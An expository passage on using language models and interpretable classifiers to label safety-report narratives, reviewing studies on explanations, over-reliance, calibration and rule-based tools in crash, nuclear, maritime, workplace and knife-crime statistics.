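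In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), 162 participants did a task similar to checking a coded field. They checked details that an AI had supposedly extracted from news articles about conservation, such as a study's location or main finding. About 30% of the details were wrong. One group checked them against the full article, another against three paragraphs found by a search program, and a third against a language model's explanation.

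People were fastest with the explanations, taking 25 seconds for each correct judgement, compared with 33 with the paragraphs and 46 with the article. Overall accuracy was similar, between 81% and 86%. But the reported averages imply that people caught about 74% of wrong details with the article, 81% with the paragraphs and only 41% with the explanations. People who read the explanations also trusted the AI more. They couldn't see the article, and Irons and colleagues had told the model to justify each answer, so a more balanced explanation might do less harm.

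Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found a clear benefit from showing people a model's explanations. They gave 80 people logic questions from the law school admission test along with ChatGPT-5's answers, and chose the questions so that the model was right on six out of ten. People who saw only its answers scored 48.5%. Those who also read its explanations scored 72.5%, above the model's own 60%. They accepted more of its correct answers and corrected 47.5% of its wrong ones, compared with 27.5% for people who saw only the answers.

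That still left more than half of the model's errors in place, and each condition had only 20 people. On visual puzzles, explanations did not improve accuracy. In a separate experiment with 27 people, accuracy rose from 37% to 50% when they saw the AI's answer. When they also read or saw an explanation, accuracy stayed at 50% but their confidence went up.

### When checking is cheaper than redoing the task

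Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that these results are mixed because people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the effort of doing the task themselves and the ease of just accepting the answer. If checking an explanation takes as much work as the task, many people will skip both and accept the answer. An explanation should therefore reduce over-reliance only when it makes checking much easier.

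In five experiments, a total of 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations did not change over-reliance on easy mazes but reduced it on harder ones, and the reduction was larger when the explanations were easier to follow. Paying people more for correct answers also reduced over-reliance. Mazes are a favourable case for explanations because checking a proposed route is far easier than finding one. Fok (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argues that explanations are useful only to the extent that they let people verify the answer, and that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation method.

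For the 16-word crash narrative, an explanation can hardly make checking easier. The analyst can read the whole narrative in about five seconds, and has to read it anyway to check a written reason. A fluent reason mainly gives the analyst a way to avoid reading it. The office could hide the reason until the analyst has chosen a label, but Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier study in which measures that forced people to think, such as making them wait for the explanation, led them to accept fewer correct answers as well as fewer wrong ones.

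Reading a forty-page investigation report takes 80 minutes at 500 words a page and 250 words a minute. If the classifier labels the collision as caused by an earlier crash and quotes a sentence on page 12, the analyst can check that sentence and the surrounding page in two minutes.

This saving depends on the label. A reviewer can confirm from one passage that the investigators found an earlier crash, but checking a NO may still mean reading all forty pages to make sure they never mentioned one. A quotation can also mislead if the investigators conclude on page 31 that roadworks caused the queue after all. The tool could reduce that risk by showing the best passages for and against the label. In the study by Irons and colleagues, the choice of supporting information mattered most for details that people had to piece together from several parts of the article. For those details, the full text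 gave better results than the explanations.

### From the laboratory to a safety office

Most of these experiments assign people to conditions at random, so they can show that the explanation itself caused a change in behaviour. They are much less informative about how large the change would be in an office, because nearly all the participants were students or people recruited online. Trained analysts know what officers usually write and may be harder to mislead, but none of these studies tested analysts on their own records.

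The sessions were also short, at about 13 minutes for the beer and book reviews and 17 for the conservation articles. An analyst who has already accepted 300 correct labels that day may check the next one less carefully than someone on their tenth. Bansal and colleagues also told people after every review whether they had been right, whereas an analyst may never find out. A wrong answer cost participants a few cents, while a wrong flag could lead to a haulage company being inspected. If the maze results carry over, higher stakes should encourage checking, but a backlog would discourage it.

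The rarity of errors may matter most. Kim and colleagues made half of the answers wrong, and Irons and colleagues about 30%, but only 9% of RoBERTa's flags in Kentucky were wrong. If people reviewed those 428 flags with the same success rates as in the conservation study, those given the full text would catch 28 of the 38 false flags but wrongly reject about 36 correct ones. That would leave 46 mistakes, more than the 38 without review. Those given a language model's explanations would catch only 15 false flags but reject about 8 correct ones, leaving 31 mistakes.

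A statistics office might prefer the second result because it has fewer mistakes overall. It would be worse for enforcement, because 23 companies would still face a false flag instead of 10. Analysts reading a short narrative would probably reject fewer correct flags than novices reading a long article did, and people tend to adjust once they notice that errors are rare. An agency can measure its own rates by mixing records with known wrong labels into analysts' normal work, showing explanations to only some of the analysts, and counting how many wrong labels each group catches.

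## Trials on real safety records

An agency can avoid many of the problems with explanations by choosing a classifier that people can read in full. The classifier's own arithmetic is the explanation, so nobody has to test whether an explanation matches the model. Such classifiers usually assign more wrong labels than opaque ones. Trials on crash, nuclear, maritime and police records suggest that the difference is large for some categories and small for others.

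### Adding up the words

The made-up logistic regression gave the Unit 2 narrative a probability of 0.73 from a total of 1.0, which included 1.2 for "queue" and a constant of −2.0. If the driver asks whether the flag depended on "queue", the analyst subtracts 1.2 from the total. This leaves −0.2, a probability of 0.45, so the label becomes NO. The answer is exact and requires no extra model runs. A word adds the same amount whatever other words are present, so a deletion score and a Shapley value for the total would both be 1.2 for "queue".

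Naive Bayes, an older method, also gives each word a fixed contribution. It starts with the odds that any record belongs to the category and multiplies them by one ratio per word:

odds = prior odds × product over words of [frequency of the word in records with the category / frequency in records without it]

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum.

Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission read the reports that power plants file after safety-related events to decide whether human performance played a part. *Advancing NRC Event Analysis* (Homiack) describes a naive Bayes classifier for this task, built from 14,533 labelled records from 1993 to 2017. Of these records, 32% involved human factors, so the prior odds are 32/68, or 0.47. Words such as "crew" and "briefing" counted towards human factors, while "corrosion" and "lightning" counted against.

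Suppose, with invented ratios, that "crew" is three times as common in reports with human factors as in reports without them, "briefing" four times as common and "lightning" one eighth as common. A report with all three words has odds of 0.47 × 3 × 4 × 1/8 = 0.71 of involving human factors, a probability of 0.41. Without "lightning", the probability would be 0.85.

Homiack set the classifier up to miss very little and to leave the decisions to people. For an average year of 137 reports, the expected results are:

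| | Human factors | No human factors |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier passes the report to a reviewer | 43 | 71 |
| Classifier sets the report aside | 2 | 21 |

Reviewers would read 114 reports instead of 137, or 17% fewer. They would miss two relevant reports, compared with seven or eight if 23 reports were set aside at random. Of the 114 reports they read, 71 would still be irrelevant. The reduction is projected from the average workload. Homiack gives no result for a transformer on the same reports, so the trial doesn't show how many of those 71 a transformer would have set aside.

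Even when the contributions of individual words add up exactly to the classifier's score, they don't fully explain its decision. In "The crew responded correctly to a lightning strike", the word "crew" raises the score although the crew did nothing wrong. The sum shows that "crew" counted, but not why, which depends on thousands of old labels and the habits of the people who assigned them.

Naive Bayes also treats words as independent evidence. If "crew" and "briefing" nearly always appear together as "crew briefing", and the phrase is only four times as common in reports with human factors, the probability without "lightning" should be 0.65. The classifier instead counts the same evidence twice and returns 0.85. Logistic regression adjusts for such overlaps when it learns its weights, but it may divide the weight between the two words differently when the agency retrains it.

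The sum is also not a reason for a decision. A regulator could truthfully tell the driver of Unit 2 that "queue" had added 1.2 to the sum, but the driver would still need to know what the officer wrote and why it mattered.

### The argument for readable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin makes the best-known case for interpretable classifiers in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She argues that an explanation can't match a black box on every record, because it would then be the same function and the agency could use it instead. Some explanations must therefore be wrong, and the person who receives one can't tell whether theirs is.

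Rudin also disputes that readable models are usually less accurate. On structured data with meaningful columns, such as age or number of previous convictions, simple and complex classifiers often perform about equally once analysts have prepared the data well. A readable model helps analysts prepare the data because they can see where it has learned something silly. Rudin proposes keeping black boxes out of certain high-stakes decisions wherever a readable model performs as well. A weaker version would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task.

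Rudin's claim does not apply directly to narratives, because they have no such columns. A driver's age means the same thing in every record, but "earlier" may refer to a crash, a conversation or the time of day. Someone first has to turn the text into meaningful columns, and that is most of the work. Her weaker proposal is easier to apply to text, because training a word-count classifier takes seconds. The Kentucky trial makes the comparison.

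### Secondary crashes in Kentucky

Zhang and Chen started with pairs of crashes that happened close together in place and time (within two miles and 100 minutes on motorways and similar roads). They dropped narratives that contained no word such as "crash" or "wreck", no police code and no crash reference number, which removed about half of the pairs. Four trained analysts then read the remaining 16,656 narratives from 2015 to 2022 and confirmed 3,803 secondary crashes.

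The classifiers learned from the narratives up to 2021, or in the case of the prompted models, Zhang and Chen refined the prompt. The 1,771 narratives from 2022 served as the test:

| Classifier | Found, of 437 | Missed | False flags | All errors | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 292 | 145 | 156 | 301 | 0.66 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 390 | 47 | 38 | 85 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters, prompted | 375 | 62 | 62 | 124 | 0.86 |
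| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters, prompted | 411 | 26 | 170 | 196 | 0.81 |

Logistic regression, the readable classifier, made more than three times as many mistakes as RoBERTa. If an analyst read every flagged narrative and removed the false flags, the workload would be about the same, at 448 narratives with logistic regression and 428 with RoBERTa. But logistic regression would leave 98 fewer secondary crashes in the database, a real loss for an agency whose main problem is underreporting.

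But the trial probably overstates how much performance a model must give up to be readable. Its logistic regression used scaled counts of single words, the simplest version of the method, so it could not give a weight to the phrase "earlier crash" or to "backed up" followed by "wreck". A person can read a list of weighted phrases as easily as a list of weighted words. An earlier Michigan study, which Chen and colleagues review, used phrases of up to three words and identified whether a narrative described a hazardous action with 92.8% accuracy, though it had only 276 narratives. Zhang and Chen also cite earlier work on secondary crashes in which logistic regression reached an F1 of 0.75, so the 0.66 is not the method's limit.

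RoBERTa's published precision also depends on the filter used to select the test narratives. A quarter of those narratives described secondary crashes, a far higher share than in the whole database. RoBERTa wrongly flagged 38 of the 1,334 other crashes, or 2.8%. At that rate, running it on a full year's 150,000 narratives would produce more than 4,000 false flags, ten times the number of secondary crashes it found in the test. The true number would probably be lower, because crashes with no other crash nearby should be easier to rule out, but an agency that wants the published precision should apply the same filter first.

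Zhang and Chen suggest running several models and sending the records on which the models disagree to a person. This method requires no explanations. The prompted models wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label, but the trial scored only the labels. Llama's F1 of 0.86 is therefore not evidence that its explanations identified what produced its answers.

### What SHAP studies of crash narratives checked

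Other crash researchers have published explanations, usually SHAP values. Chen and colleagues report that Jaradat and colleagues used SHAP to find the words that most influenced a BERT-based classifier's predictions of injury severity, and that the classifier was about 99% accurate on American and Jordanian data. They also report that another group used SHAP to explain contributing factors, and that Zhen and Yang used gradients to show what drove each prediction.

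The accuracy figures measure only how well the model predicts. Chen and colleagues describe no test in these studies of whether the model relied on the highlighted words. A basic check would be to delete the top-ranked words from a few hundred unseen narratives and compare the effect on predictions with that of deleting random words.

Even a faithful ranking would need careful reading. A severity classifier might rely heavily on "hospital" because officers write that word after someone has been hurt. The ranking would then show how the classifier recognises serious crashes but would not help a safety office find their causes.

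Chen and colleagues assembled the "narratives" in their title from coded fields such as weather, road type and driver age, for 582,307 two-vehicle crashes. Their own model was 80% accurate, but this is also weaker evidence about officers' prose than the title suggests, because the trial did not test how the model would handle an officer's spelling, abbreviations or omissions.

### Keyword rules against newer language models

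The prompted models in Kentucky were open models that an agency could run itself in 2025. In July 2026, Bharati and colleagues compared six newer commercial models with a short list of keyword rules on 4,194 fatal crashes in Arkansas. Each system filled in six coded fields from the crash narrative, and the researchers checked the results against the official database.

The rules did almost as well as the best model, GPT-5.5 (High), on Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect. Bharati and colleagues found an average kappa of 0.275 for the model and 0.264 for the rules. The rules had higher raw agreement, at 57% against the model's 39%. A program that always gave the most common answer had 77% raw agreement but a kappa of zero.

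Much of the gap in raw agreement comes from "unknown" answers, which the researchers scored as disagreements whenever the database had a specific value. The prompt told the models to answer "unknown" when the narrative did not settle the matter. Officers seldom mention that a crash was outside a work zone, for example, so the models mostly answered "unknown", while the keyword program defaulted to "no", the official entry for 98% of crashes. GPT-5.5 (High) gave a specific answer for 43% of the values, and 89% of those answers matched the database. On whether a pedestrian or cyclist was involved, its answers matched in 97.5% of crashes, compared with 87.1% if the answer were always that none was involved.

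So the benchmark doesn't establish that keyword rules extract information from narratives as well as language models do. The database is also an imperfect standard, since the officer filled it in using more than the narrative. The result does support Bharati and colleagues' advice to test each field separately and run a simple program alongside for comparison. It also shows a weakness in using disagreement between models to choose records for review. All six models gave the same answer about lighting in 99.5% of crashes, and nearly all of those answers were "unknown".

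Rafe and Das found a similar pattern in Texas when they compared keyword rules with Jev, the commercial model that returns only probabilities. They used kappa to measure how well each method agreed with the coded fields. The two scored about the same on fatigue (0.68 for the rules and 0.71 for Jev) and alcohol (0.68 and 0.70), which officers describe with a small vocabulary. On hydroplaning, which officers describe in many ways, the rules scored 0.50 and Jev 0.75.

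### Checking the probabilities instead

A probability can help an analyst more than an explanation does, but only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the records it scores at 0.8 belong to the category. Rafe and Das tested this in September 2026 with 400 narratives and 16 yes/no questions. Three coders with graduate training in transportation safety answered the questions from the narratives, without seeing any model's answers, and produced 2,416 usable judgements.

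| Model | F1 | Average gap between probability and actual frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.908 | 2.3 percentage points |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.967 | 2.8 percentage points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.885 | 0.3 percentage points |

The most accurate model gave the least reliable probabilities, and the least accurate model gave the most reliable ones, so an agency needs to test accuracy and calibration separately. The two general models had to write their probabilities as text, so a written confidence figure can be reliable. An agency can only find out whether it is by comparing it with human labels. Both companies have since released newer models, so this ranking is out of date.

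Jev's probabilities were too high overall. They averaged 4.8%, while the true share was 2.7%. Rafe and Das corrected them with a formula that has two adjustable numbers:

corrected probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × log[p/(1 − p)]))

Across all the questions, the best fit was a = −0.82 and b = 1.63. With these values, the formula changes a returned probability of 0.50 to 0.31 and one of 0.90 to 0.94. When fitted on half of the narratives and tested on the other half, the formula reduced the average gap from 2.3 to 0.7 percentage points. Each coder spent about three and a half hours labelling.

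Rare categories were also a problem, because Jev never returned a probability below 0.01. It flagged a mention of pregnancy in 0.12% of narratives, but its average probability for that question was 1.18%. An office that added up the raw probabilities to estimate the number of narratives mentioning pregnancy would get a total about ten times too high.

Once the probabilities have been checked against human labels, an office can work out how many flagged records people need to read. It accepts the records with the highest probabilities unread, as long as at least 90% of those accepted are correct, and people read the rest. For all 16 questions together, they would need to read only 0.8% of the flagged records, but the share was 72% for wrong-way driving and 64% for unbelted occupants.

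Those figures depend on what counts as correct. With the coded fields as the standard, people would need to read essentially every flag for eight of the nine questions that had a matching field. The fields omit much of what officers write. Jev's kappa for drug involvement was 0.48 against the coded field and 0.96 against the human coders. Rafe and Das also left out the few judgements on which coders disagreed or were unsure. If Jev was wrong on all of them, the share people would need to read would rise from 0.8% to 6.9%.

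The calculation also covers only flagged records. For vehicle defects, 96% of the flags were right, so the calculation implies that nobody needs to read them. An office that relied on the calculation alone would publish a count that was far too low, because Jev missed 46% of the narratives that mentioned a defect.

### Readable steps around an opaque model

A classifier can be partly readable. One design has a language model answer several narrow questions about a narrative, and a simple rule combines the answers. For secondary crashes, the questions might be:

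1. Does the narrative mention a crash before this one?
2. Does it link traffic, debris or emergency crews from that crash to this collision?
3. Does it give another cause for the queue, such as roadworks?

The rule returns YES if the answers are yes, yes and no. The answers are the kind of meaningful columns that Rudin's argument requires. An agency could also use them as inputs to a logistic regression.

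Rafe and Das used a basic rule of this sort. Jev answered 27 questions about each narrative, and the program accepted the answer to a detailed question, such as the type of medical episode, only if Jev had given a probability above 0.5 that an episode had occurred. In about 4% of the narratives where that probability was 0.5 or lower, Jev still named a type. The rule discarded those 7,577 answers, and the reason is easy to understand.

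Separate answers let the analyst find the mistake. If the model missed the roadworks, the answer to question 3 is wrong, but the other two may be correct. The driver could dispute one answer by pointing to a sentence in the narrative. The agency can also change its definition by changing the rule, without modifying the model.

Each answer is still opaque. The model's parameters don't show why it linked the queue to the earlier crash, and if capital letters affected that answer, the rule would carry the error into the combined label. Splitting the task can also add errors. If each of three answers is right 95% of the time and the mistakes are unrelated, all three are right only 86% of the time. An agency would need to compare the combined labels with the answers to a single direct question on the same narratives.

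In another design, written instructions contain the whole classification method. Baker (2025), in *It's 2025*, had one language model write classification rules and a cheaper one apply them. The first model received examples of correct and wrong labels and rewrote the rules, repeating this until the results stopped improving. For survival on the *Titanic*, one set of rules that a person could apply by hand predicted death for anyone travelling with four or more siblings or spouses, and for most males who had boarded at Southampton.

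The final version took a majority vote of three such sets and beat seven simpler methods, nearly all of them readable, on five of six datasets. All six were tables, so the trial did not test how well the method handles narratives. The comparison may also have been too easy, because logistic regression scored only 68% on one artificial dataset with no noise and a straight-line boundary between the categories, where it should have been nearly perfect.

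Ordinary software can apply numerical rules exactly, but a rule such as "answer YES if the earlier crash led to this one" requires judgement, and how the model reaches its answer remains opaque. The model may also fail to follow its instructions, as it did in Jang's test on self-driving crashes. An agency could ask trained staff to apply the same instructions to a few hundred records and count how often their answers differ from the model's.

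### Near misses at sea

The systems that agencies already use range from opaque models to rules written entirely by people. A project on maritime near misses is at the opaque end. Shipping companies report these incidents voluntarily and in confidence to the US Department of Transportation. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Applying Large Language Models to Maritime Near-Miss Safety Data Analysis* (2025) covers 19,161 records from eight companies. Fewer than 2% of the records had a usable entry for the cause before a language model processed the narratives, and nearly all had one afterward.

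Maritime experts labelled 200 randomly chosen records to measure accuracy. A small model, given only a list of permitted causes, matched at least one of the experts' causes in 46–53% of the records it tried. The team then added definitions and worked examples, merged 23 causes into 11, and switched to a model more than 100 times larger. The best setup, which also used the titles and short descriptions, matched at least one cause in 83–94% of records.

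This measure is lenient because a record counts as a success even if the model found only one of three causes the experts chose. A summary with the same title from SafeMTS, the programme that collects the reports, gives the result as "over 85% accuracy". The full report defines accuracy more strictly, as matching every cause exactly, so the summary's figure seems to refer to the looser measure. Merging causes also made matches easier. "Carelessness", "Complacency/Laziness", "Distraction" and "Fatigue" all became "Mental Lapse", although a shipping company would respond differently to tired crews than to careless ones.

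Experts helped refine the prompts and supplied the test labels, and the bureau describes their continued guidance and verification as part of the process. The explanation for outsiders is an example in the published report that sets passages from one narrative beside the causes the model extracted. In the example, someone moving a chair accidentally bumped a switch that closed the watertight doors, and the model labeled the cause "Carelessness". A reader can see which passage the label came from and may well disagree with the label, but the example does not show what determined the model's choice. The output is used in confidential research on trends, so no sailor or company receives a decision based on it.

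### Workplace injuries

The Bureau of Labor Statistics once coded workplace injuries with logistic regressions, a readable type of classifier, but later replaced them with neural networks. The regressions relied on word counts, so they could not distinguish "A man fell on a car" from "A car fell on a man." In the bureau's tests, they coded at close to human accuracy or better but still made many errors. The bureau moved in 2018 to a neural network that reads words in sequence, which performed substantially better in its tests, and in 2021 to a fine-tuned transformer.

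The Bureau of Labor Statistics shifted coding to software gradually, at first using the software only for review. By its figures, software assigned none of the event-type codes in 2015, 73% in 2019 and 95% in 2021, with human coders assigning the rest. These percentages measure how much coding the bureau delegates, so they can rise without any gain in accuracy.

The share of nature-of-injury codes assigned automatically fell from 95% in 2022 to 72% in 2023. A change in the code list may partly explain the drop. In an older presentation by Measure, who worked on the bureau's software, the sanitation worker who slipped on a gym floor is coded 111 for the fracture and 422 for the fall. The bureau now uses 124 and 4312. A classifier trained on the old codes has few examples of the new ones, whether it is readable or opaque.

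The public can see what share of codes software assigns, along with examples of coded records. This suits people who use the statistics, although error rates for each code would help them more. An individual worker has little need for an explanation, because the code affects a national total, not the worker's claim or job.

### Knife crime in England and Wales

The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, chose a rule-based tool to search police records for offences involving a knife, a detail that officers had often forgotten to mark. According to the Office for National Statistics, the tool first picks out records with words such as "knife", "stab" or "puncture", then applies a dictionary and a set of rules to the text. It uses no AI and does not learn from corrections.

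In the first 12 police forces to use the final rules, the tool accepted 66% of records as knife offences, rejected 13% and sent 21% to the police for manual review. Home Office statisticians audited the automatic decisions and agreed with 98% of the acceptances and 99% of the rejections. About half of the records sent for review turned out to involve a knife, so the tool was sending people the uncertain cases.

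These rates are far better than those of the Kentucky word count, partly because the tool can leave a record unclassified and partly because the category is easier. Most knife offences contain a word for a blade or a wound, whereas whether a crash is secondary depends on how it is connected to another event. However, the tool applies its rules only to records that contain a search word, so the audit's 99% does not cover knife offences recorded without one.

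Readable rules made mistakes easy to fix. The auditors noticed that an early version counted cases of self-harm and cases where the knife was from a previous offence, so statisticians amended the rules and tested them again. They also found that police forces disagreed about whether "I will get a knife and stab you" counted when no knife was present. The new guidance excludes such threats. It also adds screwdrivers and removes broken bottles, and these two changes each moved the total by about 2%. Explaining a model could not have settled these questions, because they concern what the statistic should measure.

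In *Knife-Enabled Crime Statistics for England and Wales*, written for the UK's statistics regulator, Pont found that the tool had improved the figures. But Pont said that full public scrutiny was difficult because an outside supplier had developed the tool, and asked for more detail on the method and its limitations. The Home Office planned to bring the tool in-house. The tool was still in use in 2026, when the Home Office's *Police recorded knife enabled robbery offences methodology note* listed seven forces that supply regular robbery figures. Five used the tool and two sent in manual counts.
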